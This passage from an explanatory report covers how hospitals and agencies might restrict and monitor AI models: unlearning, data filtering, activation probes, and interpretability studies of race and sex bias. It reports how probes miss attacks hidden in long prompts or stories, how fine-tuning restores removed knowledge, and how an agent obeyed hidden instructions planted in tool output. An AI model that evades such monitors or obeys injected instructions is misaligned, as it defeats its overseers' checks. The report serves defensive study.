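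### Suppressing chemistry and biology

Lowering g everywhere makes a model worse at hard problems in general. To suppress one subject, an operator has to find the matrices that matter more for that subject than for others.

Rauba and colleagues looked for them in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, using multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. They first reduced one matrix at a time. Most reductions made no significant difference, and a few hurt particular subjects. A search then combined the promising ones, adding a reduction at a time, keeping the eight best combinations and stopping after nine rounds. It scored each combination as

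average accuracy on subjects to keep − 2 × average accuracy on subjects to suppress − penalty

where the penalty applied if any subject to keep lost more than one percentage point. The search found one combination that lowered accuracy in chemistry and another that lowered it in both chemistry and biology, while the other subjects held steady. The paper shows the size of the drops in charts and does not state them in the text.

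This is a promising demonstration on a very small model, though Rauba and colleagues call it overwhelming evidence that selective suppression is feasible. Guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, and a model this small probably starts not far above that, so its score cannot fall much. A search through many combinations will also find some that look good by luck, so an operator should check the best one on questions that the search did not use. The team ran its probe test on brackets, not chemistry, so the lower scores might mean that the model has become worse at choosing between options.

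None of the experiments used a clinical workload or required the model to write more than a short answer. A hospital's model must understand chemistry and biology, because discharge summaries are full of both. A benefits agency's model needs this knowledge less, but it must still understand a nurse's account of her back injury. Nobody has shown that the method can prevent a model from advising on a drug's dose while still letting it read about the drug.

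The paper is inconsistent about how secure the restriction is. According to an appendix, repeated queries cannot recover a suppressed capability unless the allocator raises g, but according to the impact statement, adaptive prompting or later fine-tuning may recover it. Until someone tests this on larger models, operators should plan for the possibility that suppressed capabilities can be recovered. A hospital with only two or three roles could also run a smaller model for the clerks, which is a cruder restriction but needs no special training.

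### Unlearning after training

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model performs as if it had never learned some material. A common method, RMU, trains the model so that its activations for the unwanted material point in a random direction while its activations for other text stay the same. RMU resembles the circuit breakers used for scoping.

Unlearning is meant to be permanent, unlike a low g, but it rarely lasts if someone trains the model further. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested withstood further training, and that models quickly regained nearly all of their performance on WMDP-Bio. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier tests with recovery rates above 88%.

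As with refusals, harmless training can be enough. O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breakers.

A newer way of updating the weights, tested in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), left less of the removed content recoverable with every unlearning method the study tried, and one combination stayed close to a model that had never seen the content. But a model can also resist relearning because unlearning has damaged its general ability to learn. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that models that relearn similarly little of the removed content can differ greatly in how well they learn new tasks. A hospital that plans to fine-tune an unlearned model should test both how much removed content it relearns and how well it learns new tasks.

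### Filtering before training

The other permanent method is to remove unwanted material from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, they also ran a small classifier on the flagged documents meant for the final stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

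The filtered models scored at chance on the harder version of the weapons-related test, which does not show the options side by side. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. They also withstood more than ten times as much further training as models protected by earlier methods, and fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that the amount of training they tested is still not large in absolute terms. They expect good data on dangerous subjects to be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power.

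The filtered models could still answer weapons-related questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, which matters for any system that feeds documents to a model. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with such a passage.

Medicine is a common stand-in for dangerous knowledge in this research because it is safe to study and easy to test. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data while trying to preserve biology. They hid individual medical tokens rather than deleting whole documents, so a history article with one sentence about cholera lost only the relevant words. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing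 power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

The filtered models still answered medical questions. When Rathi and Radford asked them common health questions, another model rated their answers ten times less correct than those of an unfiltered model. In a hospital this could be worse than a refusal, because a doctor can see a refusal but may not notice a wrong answer. An operator that removes a capability should therefore also train the model to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made this training work better.

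*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made medical knowledge still harder to restore by filtering out medical documents and also training the model at intervals to predict some of them badly. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, a billion-weight model trained this way needed about 20 times as much further training as one with document filtering alone. The multiple was only 1.5 when unlearning was added to filtering, and 2.2 for token filtering alone. For suppression during training, the multiple grew with model size, starting at 3 for the smallest model. But the advantage depends on the measure, since the suppressed model and the token-filtered one did equally well on medical questions after longer training.

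A local operator cannot realistically do any of this itself. By the rule of thumb from the EU example, training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models takes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

which is nearly 5,000 times the computing power of the hospital's fine-tuning run. The operator can only choose a model whose developer has filtered the data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mention filtering do not explain precisely what they removed or how they checked. With a fully open model, an operator can look for itself.

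Developers could also give different users different versions of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a removable module for each sensitive subject. Only the virology module learns from virology data, and deleting that module later removes most of the model's ability in the subject. With four modules, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. A developer could publish the version without virology and give the full one to a hospital laboratory it trusts.

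Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that a model with four such modules resisted recovery about as well as filtering did. In a separate experiment, the method performed as well as filtering at all seven model sizes tested, up to 5 billion weights. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar result with a related method, which took seven times as much further training to undo as unlearning did.

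### What each route protects against on a private server

Unlearning may be good enough against a doctor or clerk who can only send text to a secured server, even though it would fail if the hospital published the model.

| Threat | Low g for the request | Unlearning | Filtering by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member or outsider who can only send text | Helps if the request cannot raise g | Helps, but clever prompts may still get through | Helps, unless the prompt supplies the missing knowledge |
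| Hospital's own later fine-tuning | May undo it | Often undoes it | Unrelated text left it intact in tests |
| Insider who controls the server | No protection; can set g to the maximum | No protection; can load the original model | No protection; can load an unfiltered model |
| Thief who copies the weights | No protection; the file contains every term | Little protection against further training | Delays recovery, but does not prevent it |

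If fine-tuning brings back knowledge that unlearning had removed, the hospital can remove it again. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* found that adding the original unlearning change to a fine-tuned model's weights lowered its WMDP-Bio score again with little downside, even when the model had been fine-tuned on the removed material itself. A hospital that controls its model's weights could do this after every update and then test the model before staff use it.

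It loses that control if it gives the modified model to a partner hospital. The partner might fine-tune the model on its own letters and restore the missing capability without ever learning that it had been missing.

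## Reading a model's activations to raise alarms during use

None of these restrictions stops every request it should, so an operator may also want to use a probe to raise an alarm about the ones that get through. IBM's researchers used their probe to reject requests, but an operator can also use one to alert a person to something that needs checking, such as a question about a dangerous drug dose or a message that contains a patient's address.

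### How to build a probe

Suppose a hospital wants to know when a conversation with its model could lead to serious harm. It would take these steps:

1. **Collect examples.** Gather a few thousand conversations and label each one 1 (high-stakes) or 0 (ordinary).
2. **Record activations.** Run each conversation through the model and save the activations at one layer, often near the middle. This gives one list of numbers per token. The hospital has to protect these lists as carefully as the conversations themselves.
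3. **Combine the tokens.** Average the lists into a single list, a, or give some tokens more weight than others.
4. **Fit a classifier.** Learn a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that turn a into a probability.
5. **Set a threshold.** Use conversations that played no part in training to choose the probability above which the alarm goes off.

The usual classifier is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

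Here w·a is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for high-stakes conversations and close to 0 for ordinary ones. For example, if a = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, then w·a + b = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so p is about 0.73. That score would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

The alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation. This takes far more computation, because the probe reuses activations that the first model has to compute anyway. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, so a simple probe does 8,192 multiplications per token. A second model with 12 billion weights does about 12 billion, or 1.5 million times as many. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that recording the activations of a model with 7 billion weights caused no measurable delay for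 single requests and slowed batches of eight by less than 0.1%.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built the kind of probe our hospital wants, using activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They called a conversation high-stakes if the text indicated that the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, as medical advice can.

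GPT-4o generated the training examples, starting with high-stakes and low-stakes situations and then writing messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. The team removed examples that could be classified from a few words, such as "trivial". The team then tested the probe on six other collections of text, including medical reports and conversations between doctors and patients.

The best-performing probes either averaged over all the tokens or learned which ones to weight more heavily. Probes that used only the last token performed badly.

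Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. By this measure, the best probes did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion weights prompted or fine-tuned for the task. But when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

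A hospital could improve on this by labelling a few of its own examples. Adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run helped, and with more of them the probe outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic examples were still useful with 256 local ones, so a hospital has reason to train on both.

GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, and the team mostly agreed with the labels they checked by hand. But they discarded any conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which made the tests easier than real use. A hospital's staff will send ambiguous requests too, and the probe will have to score them.

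### What went wrong with long prompts

Google has used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini, its hosted model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how they developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens that were mostly harmless code.

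| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 63% |
| Probe that learns how to weight tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10% | 88% | 36% |
| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82% | 10% | 0% | 21% |
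| Probe that Google selected | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% | 14% |

Averaging token scores fails on long inputs because harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose each harmful token scores 8, every other token scores −2, and an average above zero raises an alarm. Forty harmful tokens in a message of 100 give an average of 2, which raises an alarm. The same forty in a file of 10,000 tokens give an average of −1.96, which does not.

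The probe can use the highest-scoring tokens instead, but a long prompt has many more tokens that might score highly by accident. This is probably why one such probe flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the probe Google selected computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average as its score. An isolated odd token has less effect on this score, and harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower it.

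Training the second probe in the table on long prompts also cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1%, but made training 22 times as expensive. A ten-page patient file also makes attacks harder to catch, though to a lesser degree, and a hospital that tests its probe only on short questions won't notice the problem. The hospital might be able to afford training on longer prompts because its files are much shorter than a million tokens.

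When another model disguised attacks as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Anyone who can train the monitored model can train it to defeat monitors like these.

### Finding personal data

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses probes to find personal data in messages to its AI agents, so it can remove the data before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains how the two companies built the probes. Goodfire develops tools for studying the inside of models, so it has an interest in the result.

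The probes read a "sidecar", a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that runs alongside the model answering the user and receives every message too. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the sidecar's activations as 32,768 features, and a classifier uses them to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Rakuten didn't want to train on customers' data, so it used only synthetic messages for training.

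Goodfire reports an F1 score of 96% for a probe that reads a Llama model's activations to detect personal data. The same model scored 51% when asked to find the data itself. Language models that performed about as well as the probe cost 10 to 500 times as much to run.

A hospital may not need a probe for this, though. Goodfire also fine-tuned an ordinary text classifier, much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. It matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal details and beat it at finding at least half of each one. The Lausanne results on personal details support the same conclusion. Goodfire argues that probes make more sense for an organisation that wants to detect many different things, because each extra probe on the same sidecar adds almost no computation. A hospital would need to detect more categories of personal details than Rakuten does, such as dates and record numbers.

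### Probes that stop working after an update

A probe trained on one version of a model may not work on the next.

A model's activations can represent the same information in different forms. In the earlier example, a = (2, 1) gave a probability of 0.73. Suppose fine-tuning swaps the two numbers and adjusts the later layers to match. The model's answers stay the same and the activations still contain the information the probe needs, but the probe now receives (1, 2), computes 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5 and gives a probability of 0.18. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a general version of this for the final layer. If two models always give the same output scores, then under certain conditions their final activations differ only by a reversible linear transformation, possibly with a constant shift.

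Real updates also change the model's answers, so experiments are needed to find out how often probes fail. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained simple probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal data, and requests the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again, at six layers and with five versions of each probe. One update was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA on top of a quantised model.

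| Update | Probes that lost at least 0.05 in AUROC | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three types) | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA kept in separate matrices | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

A hospital that only compresses its model can probably keep its probes after a quick check, but if it fine-tunes the model, it should assume the probes need retesting, even if it keeps the LoRA in a separate file.

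Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with 57% losing at least 0.05 across all the updates, compared with 8% of the refusal probes. This is a problem for hospitals, which would care about personal data more than most operators. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal details from text, which may have made this result worse. Rakuten's design avoids the problem because an operator can fine-tune the model that answers users and leave the sidecar alone, so the probe continues to read the activations it was trained on. However, the operator has to run a second model.

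The high-stakes probes' AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, their detection rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. An operator should therefore retest a probe at the threshold it uses rather than rely on AUROC alone.

The exact percentages will not carry over to other hospitals. The 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update came from only two fairly small models and four datasets. The failures also clustered in particular layers, so an operator could choose a layer with fewer failures.

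Duan's repair needs no new labels:

1. Run the same set of unlabelled texts through the old model and the updated one.
2. Fit a matrix that converts the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible.
3. Apply this matrix to the new activations before the old probe reads them.

In a separate test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair and this method repaired all of them. The standard for repair was lenient, since recovering half of the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70 was enough, but the detailed results are also good. For example, the personal-data probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. To use this method, the hospital has to keep a copy of the old model, which is easy when it holds the weights. It should also set the threshold again after the repair.

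### Moving a probe to a different model

If the hospital replaces Llama with Qwen, the two models' activations may not even have the same length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get round this with a few hundred reference texts, called anchors, which both models process. The method describes each new text by how far its activations are from those of each anchor. The distance is the angle between the two lists of activations, u and v:

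angle = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 angles, whichever model processed it. A probe trained on the angles from one model can therefore read the angles from another. The method joins the activations from all the layers, so nobody has to work out which layer in Qwen corresponds to layer 31 in Llama.

The Qualcomm researchers tested this on detecting unsafe answers, using two public datasets. Moving the probe to another model lowered AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86 on the first dataset and from 0.88 to 0.84 on the second. These models were in the group the researchers used to choose which probe to move. On models from other families, AUROC on the two datasets was 0.79 and 0.88 for OLMo-3-7B, but only 0.63 and 0.73 for Gemma-3-12B, and 0.58 and 0.67 for gpt-oss-20B. The first figure in each pair is uncertain because these models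 gave few unsafe answers on that dataset.

A transferred probe for predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem did no better than chance on gpt-oss, with an AUROC of 0.52. A new probe trained on gpt-oss reached about 0.79, so the model's activations contained information that the transferred probe missed. The operator could not have detected this failure from unlabelled data alone. A hospital that uses a probe trained elsewhere still needs some labelled examples of its own to check that it works.

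Bakker and Louizos also fine-tuned two Qwen models with LoRA and QLoRA and found that probes based on anchors degraded less than ordinary ones. A hospital that expects to update its model often might use anchors from the start. Lee and Kondor report moving safety probes from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labels for Mistral, by matching only the parts of the activations that the probes could read.

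### What happens after an alarm

Suppose staff send 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are unsafe. The probe detects 90% of the unsafe requests and gives false alarms on 1% of the safe ones:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are true: 9 / 109 ≈ 8%

At three minutes per alarm, reviewing takes nearly five and a half hours a day. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be true. At the rates McKenzie and colleagues measured, the reviewer would find only about 4 of the 10 unsafe requests among 104 alarms, and the other 6 would raise no alarm.

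This is manageable if an alarm leads to a review, but much less manageable if it blocks the request, because 100 staff a day would be refused an answer they were entitled to. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects users.

The cheapest improvement is to have a language model check some of the requests. If a second model on the hospital's server confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, the reviewer would see about 18 alarms, 8 of them true. This assumes that the second model doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the probe. Google's version uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest, which was 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error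 bars are wide.

A high AUROC is a poor guide to how an alarm will perform. Gao tested probes on an agent that had read a tool's output containing hidden instructions from an attacker. One probe predicted whether the agent would obey those instructions with an AUROC of 0.92. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed 40 such cases, so this is weak evidence about that probe, but it clearly shows how far AUROC can differ from the share of cases detected at a set threshold.

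Gao lists what an operator should settle before it trusts an alarm. For a hospital, the list raises several practical questions.

**What counts as one case?** A conversation gives the probe a new chance to raise a false alarm with every message. If the false alarm rate is p per message and the errors are independent, the rate for a conversation of n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 10, this is 40%. Even with p = 1%, it is nearly 10%. Errors in the same conversation are probably somewhat correlated, which would make the true figures lower.

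**Are there enough safe examples to set the threshold?** The strictest choice is to put the threshold at the highest score among the safe examples. To be 95% confident that this keeps the false alarm rate to α or below, the hospital needs at least

log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

independent safe cases. That is 59 for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Ten messages from one conversation count as one case, not ten. One of Gao's tests had only 23 safe cases, so no threshold could meet even a 10% limit with this confidence.

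A monitor may raise more false alarms than expected if the examples used to set its threshold don't resemble real use. In the agent test, Gao set thresholds for a false alarm rate of 10%, but two of the main monitors produced rates of 19% and 20% on new cases. A hospital that sets its threshold in radiology and then opens the model to every department could see a similar increase.

The hospital should compare the probe with a cheaper monitor that reads only the text available at the same moment. It should also count reviewers' time and the cost of interrupting staff, which Gao did not measure.

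### Rules that an operator can write

A single probe for "unsafe" requests gives the reviewer a score but no reason for it. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a classifier to recognise many small elements of behaviour, such as making a threat or asking for payment details, which an operator then combines into rules. One example rule refuses a request if the model is creating content and that content tells someone to click on something, grant access or give personal information. Either condition alone is usually harmless, but together they suggest a phishing email.

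To train the classifier to recognise an element, the operator collects or generates a few hundred short texts that express it. The operator then instructs the model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and the software records the model's activations as it writes. This made elements easier to recognise than having the model only read the texts. In use, the classifier labels every token, and a rule applies once all its required elements have appeared. The software can then stop the model, replace its answer or alter its activations.

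A benefits agency could use a rule to catch a drafting tool that starts to decide claims:

`alert if task:addressing_claimant AND task:stating_eligibility`

The agency can change this rule without retraining anything if the classifier already detects both elements. Someone reviewing the alarm can also see which words triggered each part.

An exception in a rule can suppress alarms for longer than intended, and this is easy to miss. Rozenfeld and colleagues usually count an element as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation. Suppose a hospital's rule raises an alarm when the model recommends a drug dose, except when it is summarising a file. If a doctor asks for a summary first, the exception would apply to the rest of the conversation, and later dose recommendations would not raise an alarm. Counting only elements that appeared recently would reduce the problem.

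The classifier also reads activations, so fine-tuning the model could make it less accurate, as it could any other probe. But the rules and examples are ordinary text, so after an update the hospital can run the same examples through the new model and retrain the classifier without relabelling them. It can also share the examples with a hospital that uses a different model.

### Wording or behaviour?

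A probe might detect little more than the words that tend to appear in dangerous conversations. In that case, a word-based filter might work as well without access to the model's activations.

Gao's results on the high-stakes task partly support this suspicion. A classifier that used only the words reached an AUROC of 0.940, and one that used activations reached 0.945. With thresholds set to keep false alarms to 5%, the difference was larger. The word classifier caught 38% of high-stakes texts, the activation classifier caught 50%, and the two together caught 64%. Activations therefore helped detection, though less than one might expect.

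For some purposes, such as detecting addresses, it doesn't matter if a probe relies on wording, because an address is personal data whatever the model does with it. Relying on wording matters more when the operator wants to know something that the text doesn't show. For example, if a doctor writes "I think this is pneumonia" and the model agrees, the hospital might want to know whether the model would have given the same diagnosis without the hint.

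In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on questions like this. In one task, people described a personal conflict, asked whether they were in the wrong and hinted at the answer they wanted. The monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. In another, an agent reviewed a code change that came with a hidden instruction to accept it. The monitor was a LoRA that switched on after the conversation ended, so it could use everything the model had computed up to then.

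The team trained one monitor on the model's original computations and others on altered reruns of the same conversation. All of them had to predict what the model had done in the original run. The results for Qwen3-14B were typical:

| What the monitor could read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original computations | 0.96 |
| Rerun with the conversation quoted inside a single message | 0.95 |
| Rerun with an added note saying that it is a replay | 0.95 |
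| Rerun with the text paraphrased | 0.88 |

Across all the models and tasks, using the original computations instead of the best rerun improved performance by at most 0.014. Paraphrasing lowered performance by several times as much. A much simpler predictor, based only on how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other, reached 0.92.

This suggests that a hospital could run its monitor later, on saved conversations, and lose very little accuracy, except when an answer depends on small differences in wording. The original computations helped noticeably more on conversations where a paraphrase changed what the model did, so a hospital that wants to detect hints swaying a diagnosis should include such cases in its tests. The result doesn't show that a word filter would do as well, because every rerun used the same model, which could have reacted to the text much as it did before.

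## Looking inside clinical models for the use of race and sex

Suppose a hospital's model rates a woman with anxiety as at risk of depression, but not a man with an almost identical file. The hospital wants to know whether the model used the patient's sex and, if so, whether staff can find and change the part of the model responsible. A probe can show that the model's activations contain the patient's sex, but not that the model uses it.

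### How activation patching works

Activation patching tests whether the information at one place in a model affects its answer. The operator copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. For two descriptions that differ only in the word "woman" or "man", the steps are:

1. **Run the woman's description.** Save the activations for every token at every layer, and note the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked about depression. Suppose it is 60%.
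2. **Run the man's description.** Suppose the probability is 40%.
3. **Run the man's description again with one change.** At one token and one layer, replace the activations with those from the woman's run. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. **Compare the answers.** If the probability rises to 56%, the copied activations account for (56 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 80% of the difference. If it stays at 40%, copying them had no effect.
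5. **Repeat at other tokens and layers.** This gives a map of where the patient's sex affects the answer.

Only the copied activations differ between steps 2 and 3, so they must have caused any change in the answer. A probe could detect the patient's sex equally well at a place in the model where copying changes the answer and at one where it doesn't.

The operator should copy only a small part of the activations at a time. Copying every token's activations at one layer would make the rest of the computation identical to the woman's run, so the answer would change but the operator couldn't tell which activations mattered.

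### Where one model represents sex and race

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied patching to OLMo-7B-Instruct, a fully open model with 7 billion weights. They asked it to invent short descriptions of patients with a given disease. Women made up 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients and 98% of its sarcoidosis patients, compared with about 76% and 64% of patients in American studies.

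The team copied the activations for the word "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male", rather than from a matched patient, into the run at the name of the disease. This had the most effect at layer 18, near the middle of the model. Copying the activations unchanged did not make the patients male, but doubling them first made every patient male and changed little else. Amplified activations for the word "prostate" had the same effect, so the model represents sex even when the text only implies it.

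In the patient descriptions the model invented, 69% of sarcoidosis patients were Black and 74% of hepatitis B patients were Asian, compared with about 38% and 21% in American studies. Information about race was spread across more of the model's layers than information about sex. Patching affected race at an early layer and at several middle ones. Patching a single layer had less effect on race than on sex, and patching eleven neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one.

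Ahsan and colleagues then used 1,000 real hospital notes to ask OLMo whether patients with anxiety were at risk of depression. They assigned each patient a sex or race by patching, and separately by stating it in the prompt.

| Difference in the share rated at risk | Assigned by patching | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +3.5 points | +3.6 points |
| Black patients compared with white | +8.3 points | +4.3 points |

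The patching figure for race is uncertain because it varied by 5.8 points either way across four wordings of the question. The team also doubled the activations in this test, so the result shows that a strong signal can change the answer, but the weaker signal in an ordinary file might not. To find out, an operator has to remove the signal and see whether the difference between patients shrinks.

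### Removing features linked to race

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tried this with sparse autoencoders on two sizes of Gemma 2. To find features linked to race, they trained a classifier to predict whether a patient was Black or white from the autoencoder's features for the patient's discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

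In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to stigmatising details such as cocaine use and time in prison. An operator who relied on published labels could easily misread such features. One feature labelled as being about vehicle repairs responded to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes, so the researchers had to relabel the features using clinical text.

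They next strengthened the feature for Black patients while the models read 500 hospital notes and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, though these features came from later layers, so the comparison is not exact. None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race, so a doctor who relied on it would not learn that race had changed the answer.

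Removing the feature worked well when the models invented patients:

| Condition (model size) | Black patients, unchanged model | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ahsan and Wallace treat a lower share as better. But fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common among Black women, so the right target is their actual share of patients, which could be above or below these figures.

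Removing features had much less effect on real notes. The researchers added the patient's race to each note and compared the log odds of a "yes" answer, log(p_yes / p_no), between the Black and white versions. The largest gap was 0.51, for fibroids, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 62%. Removing all the race-related features they had found reduced this gap by only 0.05. For high blood pressure in pregnancy, it reduced a gap of 0.18 by 0.03, and it had no effect in the other three tests. Removing features from five layers at once was no better.

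Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, the model overcorrected and became more likely to flag white patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model may represent race with very few features when it invents a patient, but mixes race with clinical concepts when it reads a full note. If a feature for a disease also carries information about race, removing that feature could make the diagnosis less accurate.

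### Reading a signal and correcting the answer

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of research as underexplored in biomedicine. The 2026 studies suggest that finding information in a model is still much easier than using that information to correct the model.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied missed emergencies rather than race or sex. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model itself flagged only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases.

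- Strengthening 20 hazard-related features in a sparse autoencoder corrected none of the 79 misses.
- A form of activation patching corrected 6 misses but spoiled 6 correct answers.
- The most successful method pushed the activations strongly in a direction linked to correct answers. It corrected 19 misses and spoiled 4 correct answers.

The autoencoder result is weak evidence against autoencoders in general. The team trained its autoencoder on only these 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features were active for each token, far too many to interpret easily.

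Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied indirect signs of race in real hospital notes, such as a patient's language or country of origin. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B to guess patients' race from these signs alone, it classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian, although the most common language sign in that group was speaking Russian. Reversing the effect of a few neurons linked to explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of the wrong guesses. Reversing neurons linked to countries and languages worked less well, probably because other parts of the model carry the same information. Hu and colleagues did not test whether any of this changes a diagnosis or treatment.

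Removing a signal can also increase the differences it was meant to reduce. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports an experiment in which removing the internal direction for gender from models that recommend books and films made their recommendations for men and women differ more.

### Changing the patient's race in the prompt

An operator can also test a model from outside by changing the patient's race in the text and counting how many answers change. But models often change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a clinical agent that made a different decision in 8.7% of paired reruns of the same prompt. If 12% of such a model's answers changed when the patient's race did, race might explain only about 3 of those 12 percentage points.

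The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose 120 answers change when a hospital replaces "white" with "Black" in 1,000 requests for pain relief. If 60 patients lose a painkiller and 60 gain one, the model is probably just unstable. If 100 lose one and 20 gain one, the hospital has a problem, because the model recommends painkillers less often when the patient is described as Black.

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and report that 20.3% of six models' answers changed. This figure is hard to interpret. They do not report how often the answers changed when the same question was run again without edits, and the added words sometimes contradicted the case. One edited question described the patient as both a 45-year-old white man and a 25-year-old woman. Each model answered the same number of questions, so the average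 of the individual models' rates should match the total, but it is 36%.

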